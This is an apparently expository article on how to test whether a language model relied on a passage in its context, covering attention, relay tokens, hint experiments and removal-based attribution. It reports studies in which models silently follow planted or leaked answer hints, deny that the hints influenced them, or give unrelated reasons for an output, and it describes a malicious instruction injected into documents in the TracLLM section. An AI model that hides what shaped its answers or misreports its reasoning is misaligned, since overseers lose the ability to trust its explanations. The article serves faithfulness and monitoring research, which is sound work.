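# Testing whether a language model relied on a passage in its context: attention, information flow and removal tests

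## What it means to rely on a passage, and how attention carries text

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time and computes each piece from all the text before it, which is called its context. The context usually holds more than a user's question. It may include documents from a search engine, instructions from a developer, or material added by mistake. Researchers who work on context attribution try to establish which parts of the context an output depends on. They can edit the context and see whether the output changes, or they can trace how information moved between positions in the text inside the model. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out a passage that shaped the answer.

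Suppose a prompt contains a chemistry question with four options, A to D, and above it a stray line from the marking sheet giving the answer as B. The model writes a paragraph of chemistry that never mentions the line, then answers B. Did the model rely on the line?

### Read, used, depended on

"Rely" could mean three things here. The model *read* the note if the note's content reached later positions in the text, so that the network's internal state at the end of the question would have been different if the note had named C. The model *used* the note if that content contributed to the model answering B. The answer *depended on* the note if the model would have answered differently without it.

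The network processes every word of its context, including words that don't affect its answer. Traces of the note may well be present at the end of the question without any later computation using them. In that case, the model arrives at B from the chemistry alone.

A model can use a passage without depending on it. The model gives each option a score, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the total to get probabilities. Suppose the chemistry adds 4 to B's score, the note adds another 4, and the other three options stay at zero. B then has a probability of 99.9 percent. Without the note it has 94.8 percent, and without the note or the chemistry it has 25 percent. The note supplied half of B's score, yet deleting it leaves the answer unchanged and lowers its probability by only about 5 percentage points.

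Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies the standard example to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it, so the shattering doesn't depend on either throw alone. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Mueller follows David Lewis in treating dependence as sufficient for causation but not necessary. In a variant called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle if she had missed. Mueller grants that clean cases of the simultaneous kind had not been found among the components of large language models, where the effects of redundant parts usually add up and each part has a measurable effect. But overdetermination by a passage and what a model learned in training must be common, since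 it can arise with any exam question the model could have answered without the passage.

An answer can also depend on the presence of a note without depending on its content. An odd line at the top of a prompt might push the model into a more careful style of working, which might change the answer even if the letter B in the note had no effect. Replacing the note with one of the same length that names C would help to distinguish the effect of the note's presence from that of its content.

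Some researchers define influence as dependence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) counts a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates, and measures the effect as the drop in the probability of the original output. This is a good thing to measure, but in the example above the drop would be close to zero for a note that supplied half the score.

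### Which claim matters when

When an exam answer leaks into a model's context, the examiner needs to know whether the model depended on it to get the question right. If the model would have answered correctly without the leak, the mark stands, regardless of how the model produced its answer internally. The model's stated reasoning is little help in deciding this. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports cases where leaked answers raised accuracy but models acknowledged them 1 to 3 percent of the time.

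For a forbidden document, by contrast, the relevant claim is that the model used it. If a company tells a model not to draw on a rival's confidential file, the model breaks the rule by drawing on it, even if it would have made the same recommendation without the file. A removal test that finds no change therefore does not show that the model followed the rule. If even reading the document is forbidden, nobody should put it in the context.

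Whether a model used a document also matters for citations. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system fetches documents and gives them to a model, which cites them in its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the model had the document in its context, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. If a model answers "Berlin" when asked for Germany's capital and cites a document that agrees, its text is the same whether it took the answer from the document or recalled it from training and then found a document that matched. They call the second case post-rationalization. One of their necessary conditions is that altering the relevant information in the document changes either the statement or the process that produces it, for instance by making the model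 answer from memory. This condition allows a citation to be faithful even if the answer would have been the same without the document.

A model's citation can change while its answer stays the same. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The experimenters then appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the model again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the Ledger article was still in the context. The same happened to 52 of 371 claims on one set of questions, about one in seven. This shows that a few matching words can be enough to move a citation. In the Joker case, however, the test cannot exclude that the model took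 Ledger's name from the plot summary on the second run, because the four added words included it.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, came at the problem from inside. They swapped internal states between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and found that the decision to cite leaned heavily on whether a name in the question matched a name in the document. The state at the answer itself was not among the most decisive. They conclude that the citation can come out of a process running in parallel to the production of the answer. Their prompts were short and followed a template, with one document each, so how far this extends to long answers over many sources is open.

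### Silence and denial

The reasoning in the chemistry example doesn't mention the note. It would be different if the model wrote that it had worked out the answer without outside help.

A model that doesn't mention the note hasn't said anything false by leaving it out. If it read the note but didn't use it, it has nothing to report, so we can fault the omission only if we have separate evidence that the model used the note. Whether a denial is true depends on which of the three claims it denies. "There was no note" denies reading, "the note played no part" denies use, and "I would have said B anyway" denies dependence. In the example with the scores, "I would have said B anyway" is true, but "the note played no part" is false.

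In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) planted hints to wrong options in exam questions, some of them tags marking B as the verified answer, and afterwards asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced it. Mehta divides the runs that followed the hint into those where the model acknowledged it in its reasoning, those where the model left it out but admitted it when asked, and those where the model left it out and then denied it. In the second group, a model that says it noticed a hint has admitted to reading it, but not to using it. The model can also still see the original prompt when it answers the follow-up question, so a "yes" may reflect rereading the prompt more than remembering the first reading.

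A model may also give an unrelated reason for its output, rather than staying silent about the text that influenced it or denying the influence. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a sentence into models' reasoning that told them to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists. The models mostly complied. When asked why Einstein was missing, they usually gave reasons that didn't hint at the instruction, such as that he overshadows other scientists who deserve a mention.

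A mention of the passage doesn't show whether the model relied on it, either. In *Lie to Me* (2026), language models acting as judges read another model's reasoning and decide whether a hint was "load-bearing" in it. A hint that the reasoning mentions only to dismiss, question or check does not count. This rule is sensible for classifying text, but the judges see only the text, and a model could dismiss the note in writing while the note still raised the score of B.

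### How a transformer moves text

Interpreting that score requires knowing how a note's contents could reach the position where the model produces its answer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers called a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer combines attention, which lets a position take in information from other positions, with a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the note contributes to the answer must leave the note's tokens through attention.

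Attention happens in several *heads* working side by side. Within a head, each token's vector yields three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the key of every token up to and including that position, and turns the results into weights. For position *i* and token *j*, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

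where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the products from growing so large that training stalls. This is the softmax function, the same conversion that turned option scores into probabilities above. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Later tokens get no weight at all, because a model that writes from left to right cannot draw on words it has yet to write.

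The head's result is then the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) works through a context of three tokens in which the final position places 30.9 percent of its attention weight on the first, 44.0 percent on the second and 25.1 percent on itself. The result is an average of the three value vectors in those proportions. If the second token's value vector were all zeros, that token would still have the largest weight but would contribute nothing to the result.

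A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. In three models, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) found that a simple classifier could not recover the topic of the text better than chance from the positions with the highest attention. The positions that did reveal the topic received about a thousandth as much attention.

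*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the question of which tokens a head moves information from as separable from what information it moves. Queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from. The value vector and an output matrix determine what is moved, and the output matrix converts the head's result back to full length before the head adds it to the vector at the current position.

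"Adds" is meant literally, because the vector at each position is a running sum of the token's starting vector and everything that heads and feed-forward networks have added to it. This sum is called the *residual stream*. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. What one layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless some layer deletes it. The stream at one token often holds information about other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every possible next token, including the score of B in the chemistry example.

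### Relay tokens

A model can rely on the note even when the final position's attention weight on it is zero in every head of every layer, so checking only those weights can miss the reliance. Suppose that in layer 5, a head at the end of option B's line attends to the note and adds information to the residual stream there that amounts to "marked correct". In layer 15, a head at the final position attends to the option lines, as some head presumably must for the model to answer, and copies that information along with the rest. The end of option B's line has then served as a relay token, which takes in content from the passage and passes it to a later position.

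Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found relays of this sort in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct club is Real Madrid or Juventus depending on the year. In four models, they blocked attention from chosen positions to the year, a few layers at a time. Blocking it from the footballer's name hurt the answer in the early-to-middle layers, while blocking it from the final word hurt the answer from the middle layers onward. They also copied the state at the last token of the name from a run with one year into a run with another. The scores shifted towards the club that was right for the copied year, so the name's state carried information about the date. For most prompts, the date reached the answer both directly and through the name, and the effects of the two routes added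 up. Tokens such as "played" carried little of the date, so not every token between the passage and the answer is a relay.

Information can move between tokens in more than one step. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) found that when a model splits a word into several tokens, the middle tokens pass information about the earlier ones to the last. Each does so within a window of two or three layers, and the window moves up by roughly one layer per token.

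In a very small network, different pieces of information can reach the answer by almost entirely separate routes. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer model on chains of arithmetic, with a few wordless "thought" positions between the problem and the answer. The last number in the chain went more or less directly to the answer position, while the result of the earlier steps travelled through the thought positions. When they blocked the answer position's attention to the thought positions and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8 percent. This shows that training can produce such a route, but not how often a large model routes a leaked answer this way.

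When a model reasons in writing, the text it writes can also relay the note's influence. If the note biases the first sentence of the chemistry reasoning towards B, that sentence can bias every later one.

The note changed the state at option B's line, and that state mattered for the answer, but it doesn't follow that the note mattered for the answer. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Similarly, option B's line matters to the answer because it describes option B, and the note may have altered some other part of the state there.

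### Observing and intervening

Recording attention weights during a run and training a classifier to detect the letter B in the residual stream are both forms of observation, because they describe a computation without changing it. To intervene, a researcher changes something, runs the model again and compares the results. Niwa and colleagues make this distinction in their own experiments. They call a change in attention weights descriptive, because a head can change what it takes from a token without affecting the answer. They then delete the contributions of those heads to test whether the answer gets worse.

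Deleting the note from the prompt blocks every route by which the note could affect the answer, including routes nobody has thought of, so it is the natural test of dependence. But deletion also changes the task. Without the note, the model may work through chemistry that it skipped the first time. If it answers B again, that is only weak evidence about how it reached B the first time.

Blocking an internal path leaves the note in place but prevents, for example, the final position from attending to it. If the answer changes, this suggests that the path carried something that mattered, provided the block didn't disrupt the network by putting it into a state that no real prompt would produce. If the answer stays the same, the content may have travelled through a relay. Mueller notes that the number of possible paths between two components grows exponentially with the number of layers between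 them, so ruling them out one at a time is infeasible in a large model.

Researchers disagree about which kind of test should settle whether a model relied on a passage. Van Dort and Heuss hold that nobody can tell from inputs and outputs alone whether a citation is faithful, since a model can produce identical text from a document or from memory. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the effect of removing a passage as the ground truth for judging any score computed from the model's internals. Much of the disagreement arises because the former are asking about use and the latter about dependence. A practical question remains about whether anyone can establish use in a model with billions of parameters, where information from the passage can travel by many routes and the answer may also have been available from a second source.

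## Hint experiments: comparing answers with and without the hint

The most direct test of dependence is to ask the model the chemistry question with and without the note. Anyone who can prompt the model can run this test, because it doesn't require access to the network's internals. In the published experiments, the researchers write the note themselves, call it a hint, and usually have it suggest a wrong option. When the hint changes the answer, they also check whether the model's stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

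### The standard design

Suppose the model answers D when it sees the question alone. The researchers pick another option, B, add a hint in favour of B, and ask again. If the model now answers B, they record a switch. They repeat this over hundreds of questions. A model may change some of its answers between runs even without a hint, so they estimate how many switches happened by chance and correct for them. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the reasoning the model wrote for each switched answer and decides whether the model acknowledged using the hint.

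Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced the design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features, such as a suggested answer, to test questions and found that these features changed the models' answers but were missing from their written explanations.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the design to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used six kinds of hint:

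- a user offers an opinion about the answer
- the transcript shows the model itself giving that answer earlier
- a small square marks the right option in a series of worked examples, and then the hinted option in the real question
- data tags above the question list an answer
- a snippet of grading code accepts only one letter
- a message tells the model that it has gained unauthorised access to the answer

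Chance switches matter because a model that changed its answer for some other reason has no influence to acknowledge. Chen and colleagues estimate how many there are from the switches to options that no hint favoured. Take the questions on which the model's first answer was not the hinted option. Let $p$ be the share on which it switches to the hinted option, $q$ the share on which it switches to some other option, and $n$ the number of options. If chance switches land evenly on the available options, then the share of switches to the hinted option that are due to the hint is

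$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Suppose each question has four options, and adding the hint to 100 questions produces 30 switches to the hinted option and 8 in total to the other two. The other two average 4 switches each, so about 4 of the 30 are due to chance, and α is 26/30, or 0.87. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of the 30 runs, the raw acknowledgement rate is 33 percent, and dividing it by α gives a corrected rate of 38 percent. This assumes that the reasoning behind a chance switch never mentions the hint.

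*Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that among runs in which the models appeared to rely on a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Leaving out the hint does not necessarily make what a model wrote false, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

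*Lie to Me* ran the same six categories on twelve models whose weights are public. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On average, 20 to 45 percent of hints produced a switch, depending on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 switches, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Models acknowledged the hint most often when the answer supposedly came from unauthorised access (79.4 percent), less often when it was presented as a professor's opinion (53.9 percent), and least often when the hint claimed that the model had given the same answer before (35.5 percent).

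DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, almost double Chen and colleagues' figure. *Lie to Me* suggests that its hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the first test, and that its judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. It also counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint, without correcting for chance. This would tend to lower its rate, so it can't explain the higher score.

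### Right hints and wrong hints

Anthropic reported, in documents accompanying its 2025 models, that newer Claude models used such hints so rarely that the test was no longer informative. A 2026 replication tested Chen and colleagues' six hints on thirty models, including ten Claude models, and found that every model still followed hints. The newer Claude models followed them less than the older ones did, and all the models followed wrong hints less often than right ones.

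When models switched to a hinted option, their reasoning was also more likely to acknowledge the hint if it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points across the thirty models. Real leaked answers are usually right, so for the examiner in the chemistry case, an acknowledgement rate measured with wrong hints probably overstates how often a model would acknowledge a real leak. *Lie to Me* cites a similar result from an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. *Unspoken Hints* found similarly low acknowledgement rates for leaked answers that raised accuracy.

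Some of the gap is an artefact. A right hint can only produce a switch on a question that the model first got wrong, and models often get such questions right on a second try without help. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 31 percent of the time. These runs look like silent use of the hint, but the model may have solved the problem by itself. The correction for chance misses most of them because it assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options, whereas second tries favour the correct one. The researchers therefore asked those questions five times in total without a hint and dropped any that the model ever got right, which removed about 41 percent of them. The median gap fell to 19 points but persisted in all thirty models.

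The judge's instructions may explain more of the gap. They required the reasoning both to mention the hint and to depend on it, and dependence is hard to see when the reasoning also contains a sound argument for the same answer. When the researchers counted mentions alone, the median gap was 21 points. They reported the two adjustments separately, so it's unclear how much of the gap would remain after both. The samples of right hints were small, often a few dozen questions per model, and many of the newest models provide only a summary of their reasoning.

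The replication did not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Chen and colleagues had reported, and the researchers could not explain the gap, even after checking a sample of questions with a second hosting company. When the model did follow a hint, its reasoning also appeared to acknowledge the hint much more often than in the original study. That difference may come from the choice of judge model. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the higher rate, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave a rate close to the original on the same transcripts.

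### What the judge counts

Two judges disagreed about one of those transcripts. The question concerns an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, and the hint is grading code that accepts only B, the option of seeking a court-appointed guardian. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 mentions the code several times, writes that it shouldn't rely on the code, and chooses C, which respects the refusal. It then writes an answer arguing for B. Claude Opus 4.8 ruled that the reasoning had credited the hint, because the model's own analysis favoured C. Claude 3 Opus ruled that it hadn't, because the model had argued against using the code. Both readings are defensible, even though the reasoning mentions the hint explicitly.

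Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how much such choices matter by applying three methods to the 10,276 switches from *Lie to Me*. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of them. Adding a panel of three language models to review whatever the patterns had missed raised this to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 percent. The disagreement varied widely with the kind of hint:

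| Hint | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Answer in data tags | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Answer the grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer from unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 883 of the professor cases, the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement and Sonnet did not, while the reverse happened in 2. Models evidently mention the professor almost every time, and the methods differ on whether they treat the opinion as a reason. The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the patterns and panel and seventh under Sonnet.

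So a single acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions. A comparison between two conditions is more reliable if it holds up under a second judge. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) also compared their judge with people who labelled 120 cases blind, and the two agreed on 88 percent. Human readers see the same text as the judge, though, so they can determine what the reasoning says about the hint but not whether the answer depended on it.

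### How the hint arrives

Whether a model counts as silent about the hint also depends on whether the judge reads its reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the two separately in 10,506 runs that hints had influenced. In 55.4 percent of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8 percent, neither did. A user who sees only the answer would miss most of the references. The study looked for keywords, so it counts a passing mention the same as an admission that the hint influenced the answer.

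In a working system, a passage often arrives in a search result or an email rather than in the question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, put identical text about a user's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in the output of a software tool that the model had apparently called. They checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preferences. All fifteen models recorded such a decision less often when the text came from the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. A second judge gave different absolute rates but reproduced the main findings.

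In that experiment, Gema and colleagues first checked that models could read the cues. Each of the eleven models given this test was shown cues by themselves and identified the favoured side more than 80 percent of the time. As Gema and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that the cues affected the answers in the main experiment. They count an answer as following the cue if it takes the cue's side, but some answers would have taken that side anyway. To limit this problem, they leave out cases where the model already took a firm position without the cue.

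Duzan and Cooper Stickland varied the wording instead. In one setting, a model chooses between two everyday options, such as two airlines, and the prompt contains a detail that counts against its usual choice. The detail appears either as a casual aside or with an instruction to act on it and hide having done so. The judge detected the influence in 62 percent of switches under the instruction but only 16 percent after the aside, because models tended to write about the instruction in their reasoning. When the developer instructed the model to concentrate on practical factors, detection after an aside fell to 5 percent, although the models switched almost as often as before. On coding tasks where the detail concerned a software library, however, the judge detected the influence in over 90 percent of switches in both conditions.

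Models are less likely to follow a hint silently when they have to calculate the answer from it than when it states the answer, as a leaked note reading "B" does. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave eleven models either a tag that stated an answer or a rule for calculating it. All eleven chose the tagged answer more often than they did with no hint, often without mentioning the tag. With the rule, silent following fell to about the no-hint level for most models, probably because they couldn't do the calculation without writing it down. They may also have been less willing to act on a hint once they had to reason about it openly, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the rule often but almost always said so.

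### From many runs to one

These figures all describe groups of runs, but the examiner may have only one run, in which the model was given the question and the note and answered B without mentioning the note.

A model's answer can change between two runs of the same prompt, because language models normally pick each token at random according to its probability. A single rerun without the note therefore can't show whether the note affected the answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single run is not enough to support causal claims and that researchers should study the distribution of runs from a prompt. They asked one model each question 100 times with a professor's hint and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers matching it by at least 10 percentage points, then traced the hint's effect through the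 reasoning sentence by sentence.

Suppose the examiner does the same on a smaller scale and gets B in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 4 of 20 without it. The note raises the probability of B by 0.70. But the examiner's question is about a run that has already produced B, and the probability that this particular B depended on the note is a different number. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call it the probability of necessity: given that the cause and the effect both occurred, how likely is it that the effect would not have occurred without the cause? Under two assumptions it is

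$$PN = \frac{P(B \mid \text{note}) - P(B \mid \text{no note})}{P(B \mid \text{note})} = \frac{0.9 - 0.2}{0.9} \approx 0.78$$

To see why, imagine 100 runs with the note, of which 90 give B. Without the note, 20 of the 100 would have given B. If those 20 are all among the 90, the other 70 depended on the note, so the share of B answers that depended on it is 70/90, or about 0.78.

The formula assumes, first, that nothing else differs systematically between runs with and without the note. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity. It holds if the examiner runs the same prompt with and without the note. It could easily fail if the examiner compared conversations that happened to contain a leak with conversations that didn't, since the leaked questions might be harder.

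The other assumption, monotonicity, is that the note never turns a model away from B. This is less secure, because a leaked answer may look like a trap and lead the model to choose something else. In the example, 10 of the 100 runs with the note don't give B, and perhaps all 10 would have given B without it. Then only 10 of the 90 runs that gave B would have done so anyway, and the probability of necessity rises to 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Without monotonicity, the probability of necessity is therefore between 0.78 and 0.89.

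More runs can't narrow that interval, because nobody observes the same run both with the note and without it. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) describes the same difficulty in lawsuits over drug side effects, where group data can at best give bounds for the individual patient. An examiner who controls the random numbers could delete the note and rerun the model with the same numbers, but the result would depend on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Two programs with identical token probabilities could give different results.

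Sampling error is an additional problem, and with 20 runs per condition it is the larger one. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.78 estimate is 0.46 to 0.91. If 100 runs per condition gave the same proportions, the interval would narrow to 0.67 to 0.85.

*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) applies group figures to a person only if that person is exchangeable with the group, meaning similar enough for the group's probabilities to apply. A run that never mentions the note may not be exchangeable with all the runs that gave B. Suppose 12 of the 18 runs that gave B mention the note and 6 don't. If the 4 in 20 that would have given B anyway are all among the silent 6, only 2 of those 6 depended on the note. If they are all among the other 12, every silent run depended on it. The probability of necessity for a silent B could therefore be anything from 0.33 to 1,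 even with the overall figure at 0.78.

Dhoot and colleagues take the share of runs in which the model silently follows the hint and subtract the share in which it picks the same option with no hint. In the example that is 0.3 minus 0.2, or 0.1. At most 20 percent of runs would have given B anyway, so at least 10 percent were both silent and dependent on the note, whether or not monotonicity holds. For the simple tag, the difference was 0.38 for GPT-5.5 and 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b. Sampling error aside, GPT-5.5 therefore gave an answer that depended on the hint, without acknowledging it, in at least 38 percent of runs. This is much stronger evidence of silent dependence than a low acknowledgement rate, because it accounts for the answers the model would have given anyway.

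The model may have used the note even if the probability of necessity is low. In the earlier example, the note supplied half of B's score, but the probability of necessity is only about 0.05.

At the other extreme, an intervention can have such a large effect that almost every run depends on it. Hao and colleagues came close to this when they inserted text into models' reasoning telling them to leave Einstein and other obvious names off lists. Qwen3-235B left out the expected item in 0.2 percent of runs normally and in 91.9 percent when the inserted text gave an extreme reason, such as hatred of humans. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is above 0.99, so hardly any of these omissions would have happened anyway. When asked why the item was missing, Qwen3-235B disclosed the inserted reason 17.9 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 5.1 percent and Qwen3-8B 1.0 percent. DeepSeek-R1's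 figure may be somewhat too low, because the researchers asked this question in every run with an inserted reason, including the roughly one quarter in which that model had kept the item. With a mild reason, such as Coca-Cola's marketing being linked to unhealthy sugar consumption, disclosure rose to 70.9 percent for Qwen3-235B, 35.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 14.2 percent for Qwen3-8B.

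## Removing passages from the context and measuring the change

Researchers running a hint experiment know which passage to remove because they planted it. Outside such experiments, an investigator may have several hundred sentences to consider, any of which could have influenced the answer. Context attribution by removal means deleting different parts of the context and scoring each part by how much its absence lowers the probability of the model's original output. This also detects effects that switching rates miss, since a deletion can make an answer less likely without changing it.

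### Scoring passages by removal

Suppose the context consists of $n$ passages, which together form the set $N$. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original output when the context contains only the passages in $S$. The leave-one-out score of passage $i$ is the drop in that probability when only passage $i$ is missing:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing each passage in turn takes one extra run per passage, so testing every token in a long prompt takes many runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that estimates every leave-one-out value to within a chosen error. The number of runs depends on that error but not on the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the output changes smoothly as tokens are gradually suppressed, and they tried the algorithm on a small model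 with one billion parameters.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, also takes account of what happens when other passages are missing. Start with an empty context, add the passages one at a time in a random order, and note how much the probability rises when passage $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

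An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of the passages, so 20 passages need more than a million runs. As *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out, this is feasible only for small numbers of documents, so researchers usually sample the orders at random.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) score sentences by removing them at random. For each run, they delete each sentence in the context with probability one half and record the probability $p$ that the language model gives its original response. They convert this to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. A LASSO penalty sets most of the linear model's weights to zero, and each sentence's weight is its score. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, with 98 sentences of context, 32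 runs were enough to identify two sentences that mattered, whose effects on the log-odds were roughly additive. The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of sentences if few of them matter.

All three methods keep the original output fixed while the context changes, so they can miss a passage's influence when one part of the output follows from another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states a man's birth year and then his age. Deleting the source for the birth year may barely affect the probability of the age, because the response still states the birth year. The same would happen in the chemistry case if the investigator deleted the note, kept the model's paragraph of chemistry, and measured only the probability of the final answer, B. The paragraph supports B, so the probability would stay high even if the note had shaped the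 whole argument. The investigator should instead score the paragraph and the answer together, or have the model write both again without the note.

### Measuring the quality of the scores

Researchers usually judge such scores with two measures, both of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. The *top-k log-probability drop* is the effect of deleting the $k$ passages with the highest scores. If $R$ is the response, $Q$ the question, $C$ the full context and $C_{-k}$ the context without those passages, then it is

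$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

A larger drop means the method found passages that mattered more. The *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS, tests whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. For each of several random removals, the researcher adds up the scores of the passages that remain and records the probability of the response. The LDS is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so it is 1 if both put the removals in the same order.

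The top-1 drop and the LDS are both removal tests. By definition, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, and ContextCite fits its model to predict something close to what the LDS measures. When a method that relies on attention weights, such as AT2, does well on these measures, it shows that the method's scores agree with the effects of removal, including in cases where those effects are misleading.

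### Passages that repeat each other

Suppose the chemistry prompt gives the answer twice, once in the stray note and again in a comment further down. The probability of B is 0.95 with both passages, 0.94 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither. Leave-one-out gives each passage 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01. For the Shapley value, each passage arrives first in half of the orders and raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.94. In the other half it arrives second and raises it from 0.94 to 0.95:

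$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.94 - 0.10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.95 - 0.94) = 0.425$$

The two Shapley values add up to 0.85, which is the effect of removing both passages.

If removing one passage barely changes the result, the model didn't need that passage given everything else in the prompt, but it may still have used it. A drop of 0.01 after deleting only the note therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the note. The model could have taken the answer entirely from the note and fallen back on the comment only when the note was gone.

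ContextCite's linear model can't represent this pattern. When fitted to all four combinations without the penalty, it predicts a probability for B of 0.83 with one passage and 0.27 with neither, but the true values are 0.94 and 0.10. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear model to fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest checking it against a few removals not used to fit it. The LDS would not reveal the problem here, because it compares only rankings. The fitted model puts the combinations in the right order, so its LDS would be a perfect 1.

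In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) show how much repetition matters. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times into long documents, which made the model give a wrong answer, and used each method to look for the passages responsible. Across three sets of documents, only 17 to 21 percent of the passages that leave-one-out picked contained the instruction, compared with 68 to 79 percent for Shapley values and 72 to 90 percent for ContextCite. When they instead gave the model each passage alone and measured the probability of the wrong answer, 94 to 98 percent of the passages picked contained the instruction.

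Testing each passage on its own fails when the answer requires combining passages. If one passage says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone makes "Alice is taller than Charlie" likely. Wang and colleagues' own method, TracLLM, therefore scores each passage in several ways and uses the highest score. To save time, it scores large groups of passages, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and repeats until single passages remain. It matched or slightly beat the single-passage test on all three sets. However, these figures count every copy of the instruction as a correct find, whether or not the model took the answer from that copy.

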